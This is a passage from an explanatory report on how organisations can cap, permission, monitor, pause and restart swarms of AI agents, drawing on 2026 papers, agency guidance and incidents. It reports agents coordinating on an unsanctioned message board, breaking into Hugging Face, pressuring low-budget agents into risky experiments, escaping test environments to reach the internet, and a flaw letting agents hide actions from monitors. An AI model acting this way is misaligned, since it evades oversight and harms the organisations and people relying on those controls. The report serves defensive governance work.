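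Some attempts exceeded the $300 cap because the software used an older model's prices, as OpenAI had not yet published Astra's (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Astra cost about twice as much, so the attempts that appeared to reach the limit had actually used between $545 and $572. An agent that had spent $300 was shown a figure of about $160, which may have affected how it paced its work. Epoch later corrected the scores and did not count a third solution that had cost $405. A cap set in tokens would not have depended on the price.

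Epoch also made attempts with larger budgets, which it reports separately from the scores. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. The limit on each official attempt did not limit this total and was not meant to.

Epoch AI compares the total with "roughly $20,000" for the benchmark run, which is about what 68 attempts would cost at the planned $300 each. But at the corrected prices, at least 65 of Astra's attempts cost $545 or more, so the run must have cost over $35,000. Anyone who compares budgets with actual spending should check that both figures use the same prices.

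### A budget is also a safety limit

Every extra step gives an agent another chance to do something harmful. In the July 2026 hacking tests, OpenAI ran its agents at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much a model can think while it works. Some levels were far above what customers can use. Agents with more reasoning effort joined the unsanctioned message board more often.

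Difficulty mattered too, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of all tasks that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

These figures fit the explanation that agents turn to forbidden methods when permitted ones have failed and they still have budget left. OpenAI set each agent's reasoning effort, so joining the board cannot have raised it. But OpenAI does not say that it assigned the settings at random, or that agents at different settings ran the same model on the same tasks. If the research model, which was responsible for most of the attack, ran at high effort more often, the choice of model could explain part of the difference.

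Effort and difficulty are also hard to separate. An agent that solves its task can stop, while one with an impossible task may continue until something ends it, and so has more time to come across the board. The correlation therefore does not prove that halving the budget would have halved the number of agents that joined, let alone prevented the break-in. An impossible task was also not enough on its own to make an agent join. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread the tasks evenly, several thousand had an unsolved one, but only about 1,200 agents of any kind used the board.

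Bai and colleagues found similar persistence in ordinary coding, without the misconduct. The eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. In the most expensive runs, agents more often reopened and edited the same files. The researchers suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task and give up. As spending on the same task rose, success levelled off at intermediate costs.

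In Epoch's case, by contrast, three of the five problems were solved only by attempts that cost more than $300. Higher caps can therefore be worthwhile for hard problems that have a solution. Converting an insurer's files is closer to the work that Bai and colleagues studied, so a lower cap would probably sacrifice little.

A budget cap can also create a risk as agents approach it. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents on the message board recruited others that had little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. The recruits had less to lose because their budgets were nearly spent. The insurer should therefore narrow an agent's permissions for the last part of its budget, so that the agent can save its work and report but not start anything new.

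The most useful safety measure is a smaller cap on each file. The insurer could tell its agents that "not converted" is an acceptable result, and have the software stop work on any file after 100 steps without a new test passing. At 9 cents a step, this would cost about $9 per file. A person could then decide whether to try the file again.

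## Turning the authorisation into enforced limits

A signed authorisation has no effect on agents until someone turns it into settings on the systems they use. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's head of operational risk approves this sentence: "Up to 200 agents may convert the claims software on a separate branch of the code, with the approved tools and made-up claims, without contacting anyone outside the company, for 48 hours from launch." For each clause, the insurer's staff must decide which software will enforce it, who will maintain the settings and how to test that they work.

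The insurer must also prevent the agents from changing the settings. The agents can write to its code repository, so an agent could edit its own limits if the insurer kept its permission files there. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and to deny them write access to logs. The insurer should keep the permission files in a separate repository that no agent can open.

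### Six clauses and their controls

The purpose is the hardest clause to enforce, because software cannot detect why an agent makes a request. But it can limit the kinds of task for which it grants permission. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which an agent declares a purpose with every request and receives permission only if that purpose is on a list. The insurer's list might contain "convert a file", "run tests" and "review a change". The accountable owner would write the list and the security team would enter it. The team would then test the limit by submitting a request for an unlisted purpose, such as correcting old claims, and checking that the software refuses it.

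Passing this test would not show that agents describe their purposes truthfully. The model itself declares the purpose, so an agent could describe almost anything as converting a file. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use the declaration only to stop an agent from getting permission for one task and using it for another.

The six agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions. The insurer's platform team would maintain the list and test it by having an agent call an unlisted tool and an outdated version of a listed one. The list should also limit what each tool can do. In an example from the agencies' guidance, an agent that installs security patches has broad write access to company devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

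The database administrator can enforce the data clause by giving agents accounts with access only to the test database. She can test this by logging in as an agent and trying to read live claims. Database permissions don't ensure that the claims in the test database are made up, so a person still has to check them.

The network team would block every outgoing connection except those the run needs. It would then test the block by trying to send an email from an agent's machine, open an outside website and fetch a file through an internal package store. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the agents must be allowed to connect to them, and everything the agents read will be sent there. The authorisation should name this exception, because the condition "without contacting anyone outside the company" would otherwise be untrue.

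The platform team would set the maximum number of agents in the software that launches them. In a trial with a limit of five, the team would request a sixth agent. It would then make one agent fail and check that the replacement counts towards the total.

To enforce the expiry clause, the security team would make every credential stop working 48 hours after launch. A timer in the launch script is not enough, because an agent that is still running could keep using the access it already has. A test should give a trial agent ten minutes of access and check that it cannot act in the eleventh minute, even over a connection it opened earlier.

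Each test that a forbidden action is refused needs a matching test that permitted work still succeeds. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) kept their enforcement software the same and introduced different mistakes into the permissions. Allowing one unnecessary outside destination, as someone might for convenience, let 30 of 45 attacks through. Three other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to transmit data, each blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

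Software can find some of these mistakes before launch. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao provide a program that checks the whole policy for dangerous combinations of permissions and for legitimate tasks that the rules make impossible. In their own banking example, it found a permission that no agent could obtain.

### Telling agents apart

These controls work much better if they can distinguish between agents. If all 200 agents shared one login, as many workloads did at OpenAI, the logs would show that the migration account had deleted a file, but not which agent had done it. Staff could not cut off the agent responsible without cutting off the other 199. The six agencies therefore recommend giving each agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys.

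A registry lists these identities and each agent's role. The agencies advise organisations to refuse access to any agent or key not in the registry, and to reconcile it periodically with the agents actually running. At the insurer, a program could compare the two lists every five minutes. If an unregistered agent is running, the security team needs to find out how it started outside the approved route. If a registered agent has finished or crashed, the program should cancel its keys before anything else can use them. The registry has to keep a record of finished agents because the insurer's limit of 200 includes replacements.

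The list of running agents should come from the machines they run on. If it came from the orchestrator, and the orchestrator had lost track of its sub-agents, both sides of the comparison would have the same wrong number and the comparison would not reveal the error.

Credentials should be short-lived as well as separate. The agencies recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao go further in their banking example, where permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single call. The insurer expects its agents to take about 60,000 steps, so software would have to issue such permissions automatically. If that software failed, the whole run would stop within seconds. A reasonable compromise would be hourly credentials for editing files on the branch and single-use ones for anything hard to reverse,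 such as deleting a database table.

A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen credential but does not prevent its use. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) ties each credential to the program that received it, so that it does not work elsewhere. In the paper's own tests, a stolen credential still worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The insurer therefore has to protect the system that issues identities at least as well as the database.

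### Passing authority to sub-agents

When an agent starts a sub-agent, it should be able to pass on only authority that it has. Tran-Truong and colleagues express this as five conditions that software checks before the sub-agent (the child) receives anything from its parent:

- purpose(child) lies within purpose(parent)
- data(child) ⊆ data(parent)
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
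- depth(child) < depth(parent)

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the child's set is also in the parent's. Depth is the number of levels of delegation still allowed. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also include expiry dates, which the prototype leaves out, so that a child's permission cannot outlast its parent's. Suppose the insurer's orchestrator starts an agent to review code, with permission to read the branch but not to write to it. The subset rule prevents the reviewer from creating a helper that can write. The insurer also allows only one level of delegation, so the reviewer cannot create any helper.

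The six agencies want delegations to carry "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A grant chain records the permissions passed along the delegation chain. At the insurer, it would run from the head of operational risk to the operator who launched the run, then to the orchestrator and the sub-agent. The record also makes it possible to withdraw authority from a whole branch. In the system by Tran-Truong and colleagues, cancelling one agent's permission also cancels the permissions of all its descendants. This matters because a sub-agent waiting in a queue may start work after its parent's task has ended.

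*CAPMAS* (2026) proposes that an action may use only the privileges shared by every participant in the chain, including agents that have permissions of their own. If a read-only agent asks one with write access to change a file, the request fails. Likewise, one agent telling another to go ahead, as happened during the attack on Hugging Face, would give the second agent no additional access.

Organisations cannot assume that their software enforces the limits they authorise. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of these three widely used agent frameworks limits delegated authority by default. They also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controls a sub-agent. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment with a shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 with narrowed permissions.

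The size of that gap depends on the size of the environment the researchers chose. The more useful result is that shared access grows with the environment, while narrowed access stays the same. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they tested their own demonstration system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing authority at each step as a design intuition that a few early sources share, and cautions against treating it as settled consensus.

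The five conditions also set only a maximum for a child's permissions. Apart from the depth, a child's permissions may be identical to its parent's, so 200 sub-agents could each hold nearly all of the orchestrator's permissions without breaking a rule. The insurer's security team would still have to define a smaller set of permissions for each kind of job.

### Checking each action outside the model

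A model that has read a malicious instruction can't be relied on to reject it. Tran-Truong and colleagues gave two small models tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. One model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases, and the other did so in 44. Separate software that applies fixed rules should therefore decide whether to carry out an action.

The check has three steps. First, the agent proposes an action in a structured form, such as "overwrite this file on the migration branch". Second, the software compares the proposal with the agent's identity, the limits of the run and any evidence the rules require. Third, it allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, define the decision as follows:

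- refuse, if any matching rule forbids the action;
- otherwise refer it to a person, if a rule requires review, if evidence is missing or if no rule matches;
- otherwise allow it.

A prohibition takes effect even when another rule would permit the same action. If one of the insurer's agents asks to overwrite a file and supplies a record of passed tests, the software allows it. Other types of document, however many, cannot replace a missing test record. If the agent asks to email a supplier, the software refuses. If it asks to delete a table in the test database and nobody has written a rule for that, the request goes to a person.

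Rules of this kind add almost no delay. Tran-Truong and colleagues measured one to two microseconds per decision. But the software can check only the actions that pass through it. An agent that can open its own internet connection can bypass the check, so the insurer also needs the network block.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their version on 2,003 attacks from two public collections, and none succeeded against agents running on GPT-5.4. They ran each test once and evaluated their own system. They also point out that the result depends on a person having written the right rules.

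### Three systems and their tests

Three other 2026 papers test complete systems for enforcing an organisation's rules. In each, the designers evaluated their own system, and none tested a large swarm.

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested a layer that checks each of an AI agent's actions before it takes effect. The agent was a seller negotiating a price, with a secret minimum of $90. It faced 50 difficult buyers, whose profiles a language model had written after the researchers studied real bargaining. Some buyers invented personal crises, while others tried to obtain bank details or insert false instructions. With GPT-5.4 as the seller and no control layer, at least one forbidden action took place in 88% of negotiations. With the layer, no forbidden actions took place, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal within the rules rose from 12% to 96%.

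In a separate comparison, reminding the seller of the rules in its instructions did not help. Violations occurred in 98% of negotiations with the reminder and 94% without any control. A check that could only block actions prevented every violation but produced valid deals in 62% of cases. The full layer produced valid deals in 94% of cases because it replaced forbidden offers with permitted ones, for instance by raising an $85 offer to $90.

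The researchers call this replacement "escalation", but no person was involved, so the experiment provides no evidence on how well people handle the cases that software refers to them. Unlike a forbidden price, a forbidden email to a customer also has no obvious nearest permitted alternative. The researchers note that indirect wording might evade their checks, and they do not report whether the layer handled false instructions as well as it handled low offers.

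*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy system for CUGA, IBM's open-source agent. The system can block a request before the agent starts planning, add instructions to the plan, add warnings to tool descriptions, pause for a person's approval before a risky action and reformat the final answer. The researchers tested it on 27 customer-service tasks in health insurance and 26 office tasks, using three models. The share of tasks completed correctly rose by 15 to 37.7 percentage points.

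These figures measure how well the agent did its job, not how many forbidden actions the system stopped. In an experiment on the office tasks, success rose from 46.2% without policies to 78.2% with five. The paper's appendix lists all five as guidance for the model, including one on how to calculate an average. None was a block or an approval step. The policies also addressed errors the agent had made on those same tasks, so the improvement on new tasks would probably be smaller.

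The guidance also increased token use by about 45% to 226%, depending on the model and the tasks. Even the smallest increase would push the insurer's estimated bill over its cap.

In a demonstration, CUGA blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. A reworded request then gets past that block and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the system finds the command in the code and waits for a person to approve it. Checking what an agent is about to do is more reliable than checking how the request was worded. However, administrators can set the approval to happen automatically, without a person.

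Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested VeriWeave Govern on 60,000 artificial cases. The system made the right decision in 98.9% of them and never allowed an action that it should have refused or referred. These results are less impressive because the program that supplied the correct answers followed the same kind of rules as the system. Removing one component at a time was more informative. The system wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases without the check for evidence, 21.2% when prohibitions no longer took precedence, and 12.8% without the rule for unknown actions.

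The second test used 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people judged each scenario independently and agreed on all of them. VeriWeave Govern matched their judgements in 80% of cases. Its only errors were unnecessary referrals, which it made for 30 of the 80 actions that both people would have allowed. Two existing rule engines, OPA and Cedar, had the same score when they applied equivalent rules, which suggests that the written rules mattered more than the choice of engine.

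Gemma 4 31B, a language model, agreed with the two people in 97.3% of cases and did not wrongly allow any. This seriously challenges the idea that fixed rules make better decisions. But only 70 of the scenarios called for refusal or review, and a model with no errors in 70 cases could still have a true error rate of about 4%. The model also worked from prepared summaries, whereas a swarm's requests may contain text written to mislead the model. The insurer could use a model to send additional cases to a person, but should not let it release an action that the fixed rules have stopped.

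Unnecessary referrals can make a control fail. If the insurer's rules referred only 1% of 60,000 steps, staff would receive a request about every five minutes for 48 hours. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers may bypass the check or approve requests mechanically. They recommend first running the rules without enforcing them and comparing the results with existing practice. The insurer could do this during its ten-agent pilot, then write more precise rules for the harmless actions that came up most often.

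### Judgements that software cannot make

Suppose the head of operational risk adds a condition that any change in how the software treats customers must be "proportionate" and "in the customer's interest". No setting corresponds to either phrase. An agent might find an old rule that pays part of a disputed claim while the insurer investigates, conclude that it conflicts with newer code and remove it. It would have used an approved tool on the right branch, and the tests would pass if none of them covered disputed claims. Whether the change harms customers depends on what the rule was for.

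Software can still identify changes that a person should review. The insurer could run the old and new versions on the same sample claims and refer any difference in the amount or date of a payment to a person. The six agencies advise that system designers or operators, never agents, should determine when an action needs human approval. Before launch, the insurer's accountable owner should name a claims specialist to decide whether a change is acceptable. If accepting it would alter the limits of the run, the head of operational risk should decide instead. The operator may hold the change in the meantime but should not approve it.

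A series of actions can also cause harm even when the rules permit each one. An agent may have good reason to read confidential records and to send messages, but one that can do both can leak the records. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao let the policy's author forbid such combinations within a session. The insurer would have to apply this rule to all 200 agents together, because otherwise one agent could read a record and pass it to another that can send it.

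Some combinations cannot be forbidden because the work requires them. In one experiment by Tran-Truong and colleagues, confidential data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked tasks without their system and in 9 with it. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. The researchers prove that any check that ignores a message's content has this weakness, because it must allow a harmless comment and cannot distinguish it from one containing a secret. In a related test, a monitor that read the content stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

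The security team should therefore list the dangerous combinations before launch and forbid those the work does not need. The head of operational risk has to decide whether to accept the rest, and should record them in the authorisation. For example, if an outside contractor can read the migration branch, she could accept the risk of a leak or require the insurer to suspend the contractor's access for the weekend.

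### The insurer's authorisation as settings

With all details invented, the result might look like this:

| Clause | Control | Maintainer | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the claims software | List of permitted tasks, with a check on every request | Accountable owner writes it, security team enters it | Agents declare their own purpose |
| Separate branch | Write access to that branch only | Platform team | Anyone who can read the branch can read what agents write there |
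| Approved tools | List of tools, versions and permitted actions | Platform team | Permitted actions may be harmful in combination |
| Made-up claims | Accounts that open only the test database | Database administrator | Permissions cannot detect real claims in the test database |
| No outside contact | Network block with named exceptions | Network team | Text still goes to the model developer |
| Up to 200 agents | Launch limit, and a registry reconciled every five minutes | Platform team for the limit, security team for the registry | An unregistered agent may run for up to five minutes unnoticed |
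| One level of delegation | Check that sub-agents receive no more authority than their parent | Security team | Sub-agents may still hold more than they need |
| 48 hours | Credentials that expire | Security team | Changes made before expiry remain |
| In the customer's interest | Referral of any change that alters a payment on sample claims | Claims specialist | The sample may not include the claims affected |

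## Supervising a run and stopping it

Once the agents are running, people still have to decide on the actions that the software refers to them and stop the run if it goes wrong.

### Approving single actions

The hypothetical insurer's head of operational risk approved the whole run before launch. She could not know then which database tables an agent would ask to delete on Saturday night, so a person has to decide on such requests as they arrive. That person can approve a single step within the limits of the authorisation but cannot widen those limits.

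The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a person approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also recommend quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In uncertain situations, an agent should by default stop and refer the matter to a person.

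The agencies propose a further check, which they call consensus controls. Several agents must agree before an action with moderate stakes goes ahead. For high stakes, a person must approve it as well. The agencies do not define the two levels, so each organisation has to sort its own actions. The insurer might do it like this:

| Stakes | Example | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Edit one file on the migration branch | Nobody, if the fixed rules allow it |
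| Moderate | Change a data format that other agents' files use | Two reviewing agents |
| High | Change the amount of a payment, or delete a table in the test database | Two reviewing agents, and the claims specialist or database administrator |
| Outside the authorisation | Email a supplier | Nobody on shift. The run needs a new authorisation |

One objection is that agents built on one model share blind spots. Suppose a reviewing agent wrongly accepts 5% of harmful changes. Two such agents would both accept only one harmful change in 400 if they erred independently, but one in 20 if they always erred together, in which case the second agent would add nothing. The insurer cannot tell from the agents' agreement which case is closer to the truth. The agencies also warn that a single compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms to spread false information.

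Agreement among agents is useful for moderate stakes because it takes little effort and catches one-off careless errors. The claims specialist could check a random sample of the changes the agents accepted. If she found no mistakes in 50, she could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 6%. This is too weak for high stakes, which is a good reason to require a person to agree as well.

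### How much a reviewer can handle

If 1% of the insurer's 60,000 steps need a person's approval, reviewers will receive 600 requests. At three minutes each, that is 30 hours of work within 48 hours. Reviewers working in shifts, one at a time, could just about manage it, but they would spend 62.5% of every shift on approvals.

Requests do not arrive evenly, so some will have to wait. If they arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies randomly around three minutes, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

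wait = 3 minutes × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy.

| Steps referred | Requests | Hours of review | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 300 | 15 | About 1 minute |
| 1% | 600 | 30 | 5 minutes |
| 1.5% | 900 | 45 | 45 minutes |
| 2% | 1,200 | 60 | The queue keeps growing |

A small error in the estimate therefore has a large effect on the wait. If the estimate from the pilot was 1% and the real figure was 1.5%, the average wait would be nine times as long. Agents would sit idle and the operator would press the reviewer to hurry.

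A reviewer can clear any queue of requests by reading less of each one. At ten seconds each, 600 approvals take 100 minutes, and the log differs from that of a careful review only in its times. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at the finance software company Basware argues that people who receive a few hundred unexplained recommendations by lunchtime are clicking through them without reviewing them. The article recommends that each request include the reason the software referred it, and that reviewers have enough time and the freedom to refuse. This is the opinion of someone who sells such software, but it is consistent with the calculation above.

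Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains better evidence, about people who review training environments (the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards). By spring 2026 the company was producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faults began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments and a person had to rule on each, but Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to training.

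Anthropic does not say how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed, or whether the workload was the reason. Judging a training task is also different from approving an agent's next step. But the reviewers were specialists checking their own company's work, and Anthropic halted the flow of new material until they could catch up. The insurer could similarly stop the software from starting new files while more than ten requests are waiting.

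The orchestrator could also send reviewers fewer requests. If 40 agents want to make the same change to 40 files, it can submit one request that lists the files. The reviewer should be able to refuse the change for individual files, since some may be exceptions. A request that nobody answers within an hour should count as refused, so that agents never act without approval because reviewers have a backlog.

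### Who may stop the run, and who may restart it

Reviewers see only the actions that reach them. If something goes wrong elsewhere, a person with stop authority must be able to act without first asking anyone else. Several people should have this authority, because an unnecessary pause usually costs much less than a missed one. Far fewer should be able to restart the run. The insurer's rules, all invented, might be:

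| Person or system | Stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Operator on shift | Any agent or the whole run | One agent, once the security team confirms a false alarm |
| Security team on call | Any agent or the whole run, including its credentials | No |
| Accountable owner | The whole run | No |
| Head of operational risk or her deputy | The whole run | The whole run |
| Monitoring software | The whole run, if nobody answers a severe alert within ten minutes | No |

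The triggers should be in writing before launch. Anything that voids the authorisation, such as a disabled safeguard or unapproved contact between agents, should pause the run. So should each of these:

- a severe alert that staff cannot explain within the time allowed
- a running agent that is missing from the registry
- a failure of the monitoring itself, since staff can no longer tell what the agents are doing.

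Stopping a run takes several steps, and their order matters. The operator first blocks the software that launches agents, because the orchestrator might otherwise replace each agent as it ends. The security team then cancels the agents' credentials, so that any agent still running can do nothing more. The platform team ends the processes and checks the machines themselves to confirm that none is left. Finally, somebody copies the logs to a place the agents could never reach. To pause a run instead, the team can suspend the credentials and keep the agents' working state.

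Restarting a run is a different kind of decision from stopping it, because the operator is under pressure to meet the Monday deadline. IT Brief New Zealand describes a simpler arrangement at OpenAI for long sessions with a single model, in which a monitor can pause the session and the user then reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. That is reasonable when one person is watching one session and knows what she asked for. In a swarm, the same rule would leave the decision to the operator, who has the strongest reason to restart.

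The head of operational risk should receive a short note before she decides. It should cover what happened, what changes staff have made, everything they have learned about the agents since her last approval, and how much time is left. The insurer's credentials expire 48 hours after launch even if the run spends ten of those hours paused, so a long pause may force her to choose between extending the run and leaving it unfinished.

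### OpenAI's rules after the break-in

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published new rules for stopping its agents. They appear in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) and in the technical report that followed on 26 August.

The process starts with a multi-stage monitor. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false; otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

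For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI was still working on a system to end evaluations automatically if the people it paged did not respond within a short time, and on tools to halt many evaluations at once, selected by type of agent, workload or task. It also promised to define who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration. This list of decisions is worth copying for any deployer, but OpenAI has not published the names or job titles of the people responsible for them. Its planned triggers for escalation include unauthorised coordination between agents,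 which the on-call staff had seen on 27 June without stopping the run.

The two half-hours can add up to an hour, and the first begins only when the monitor detects something. At the insurer's expected pace, 200 agents take about 1,250 steps in an hour. On 11 July one of OpenAI's agents obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and credentials for Hugging Face's live systems were on the agents' message board by 05:04. Both events would have fitted within the first half-hour. OpenAI has written that safeguards need to work "at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and allowing half an hour for human judgement does not meet that standard.

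Accounts of the rule also differ on whether the pause is automatic. Fortune (2026) describes an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve the alert in time, whereas OpenAI's own text requires people to carry out the pause. The difference matters because an engineer may delay a pause that software would have made at the deadline.

### Pauses at both laboratories in August

OpenAI had also stopped much of its research while it made these changes. Immediately after the incident, it paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It reviewed each workload separately before allowing that work to resume. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks, and on 18 August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the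 more secure systems first.

OpenAI's restart is a useful model because it resumed one workload at a time, so safer work could continue while the rest stayed paused. A single decision to resume everything would have had to be based on the least secure workload or disregard it. The insurer could likewise restart the agents that only run tests before those that can change the code.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. It paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones, as well as its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a newer monitor.

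Earlier that month, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The narrower pauses are consistent with that argument, since they affected the activities where safeguards had failed or were in doubt. They also show how important it is to know whether a safeguard holds. In a September follow-up, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

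Anthropic's new monitor works in the opposite order to OpenAI's rule. When it detects an agent trying aggressively to probe or escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and only then alerts a person. This suits a test that the company can run again, but ending a task that has half-updated a database would be riskier. Anthropic's monitor also covers a narrower set of behaviours than OpenAI's, which is meant to catch data theft, destructive acts and sabotage as well.

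A deployer can combine the two. At the insurer, software could immediately stop any agent that tries to reach the internet, because no legitimate task requires internet access. It could refer ambiguous behaviour, such as an odd note in the test database, to a person who has to decide within a time limit. But ending one agent's task leaves 199 others running. If the agent has already told them about a weakness, the operator has to stop them as well.

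### The rules are tested in September

On 20 September a real case arose under OpenAI's new arrangements. An agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. After one test question succeeded, it sent 18 more.

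According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitor detected this about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That comfortably met the goal for alerts, but Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, and that this caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, about two hours later than the August rule would have allowed if it applied to this alert.

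The automatic stop may have made the staff less certain of their own duty. If people expect software to end any dangerous run, a run that keeps going can look as if it has passed a check. A deployer with an automatic stop should therefore tell its staff explicitly that a run isn't necessarily safe just because the stop hasn't triggered, and that they must stop the run themselves when the time is up.

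OpenAI's later analysis found that more agents had reached outside services through the same kind of gap, and that the monitor had not rated all of these cases as severely as expected. It also found that some alerts had been misread. When an agent did not get the information it requested, its attempt to reach the outside was treated as a failure, even though its requests had left the isolated environment. Such errors can defeat any deadline, because the 30 minutes start only if a person or system rates the alert as severe. The insurer should classify an attempted outside contact by what the agent sent, whether or not it received a useful answer.

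OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out further security tests. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. The pause was much broader than the incident alone required, and OpenAI described the incident as "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. But its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that the monitor would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption had failed, the safety of other runs that relied on it was also in doubt.

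OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI first had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI also resumed using the models internally. He dates the incident to 2 September, but the earlier reports agree on 20 September.

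These reports explain what OpenAI tested but not who approved the restart, so it is unclear whether the promised decision rights were in force. Mediafax reports that OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening because of the slow stop, but does not describe the new ones. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said they had found a weakness, during a pilot review earlier in the year, that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this. The published record therefore shows that the August alerts can work quickly, but does not yet show that OpenAI can stop a run quickly.

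### False alarms and late stops

A simple rule can guide the choice between pausing too often and too late. Staff should pause when

p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the alert is genuine, H is the harm a pause would prevent, and C is the cost of pausing. Suppose a half-hour pause costs the insurer $500 in delays and staff time, and a genuine problem would cause $100,000 of damage if the agents continued. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever p is above 0.5%, even if 199 of 200 alerts are false. H is the hardest figure to estimate, and it grows with every minute of delay. If the insurer took as long to stop as OpenAI did in September, its agents would take another 3,125 steps or so.

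The rule applies to each alert separately, but the delays from false alarms add up. If the monitor raises one false alarm for every 10,000 steps, the job will have six half-hour pauses, or three hours of delay. At one per 1,000 steps, there would be 60 pauses lasting 30 hours, and the insurer could not finish by Monday. With 60 false alerts and one genuine one, a responder who dismissed them all would also be right 98% of the time.

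Pausing less of the run is usually better than raising the monitor's threshold, which would reduce false alerts but cause it to miss more genuine problems. If each of the 60 false alerts pauses only the agent concerned, the insurer loses 30 of its 9,600 agent hours, or about 0.3%. It should pause the whole run only for alerts that involve shared channels or stolen credentials, or for a second serious alert within the hour. Some risk remains, because agents may act together before the monitor connects their alerts.

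Monitoring costs money too. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate the insurer would pay about $1,080 on top of its $5,400 estimate, so the accountable owner would have to release part of her reserve. The comparison is rough because a customer normally cannot inspect a commercial model's internal activity and would need a different kind of monitor. The insurer should still include the cost in the original budget, because otherwise the monitor will look like the easiest thing to cut when money runs short.

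### A drill that tests the stop

The six agencies advise organisations to test their incident response plans regularly. OpenAI has tested one part of the process by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. Such a replay tests whether the monitor notices a problem, but not whether anybody then stops the agents, which is what failed on 20 September.

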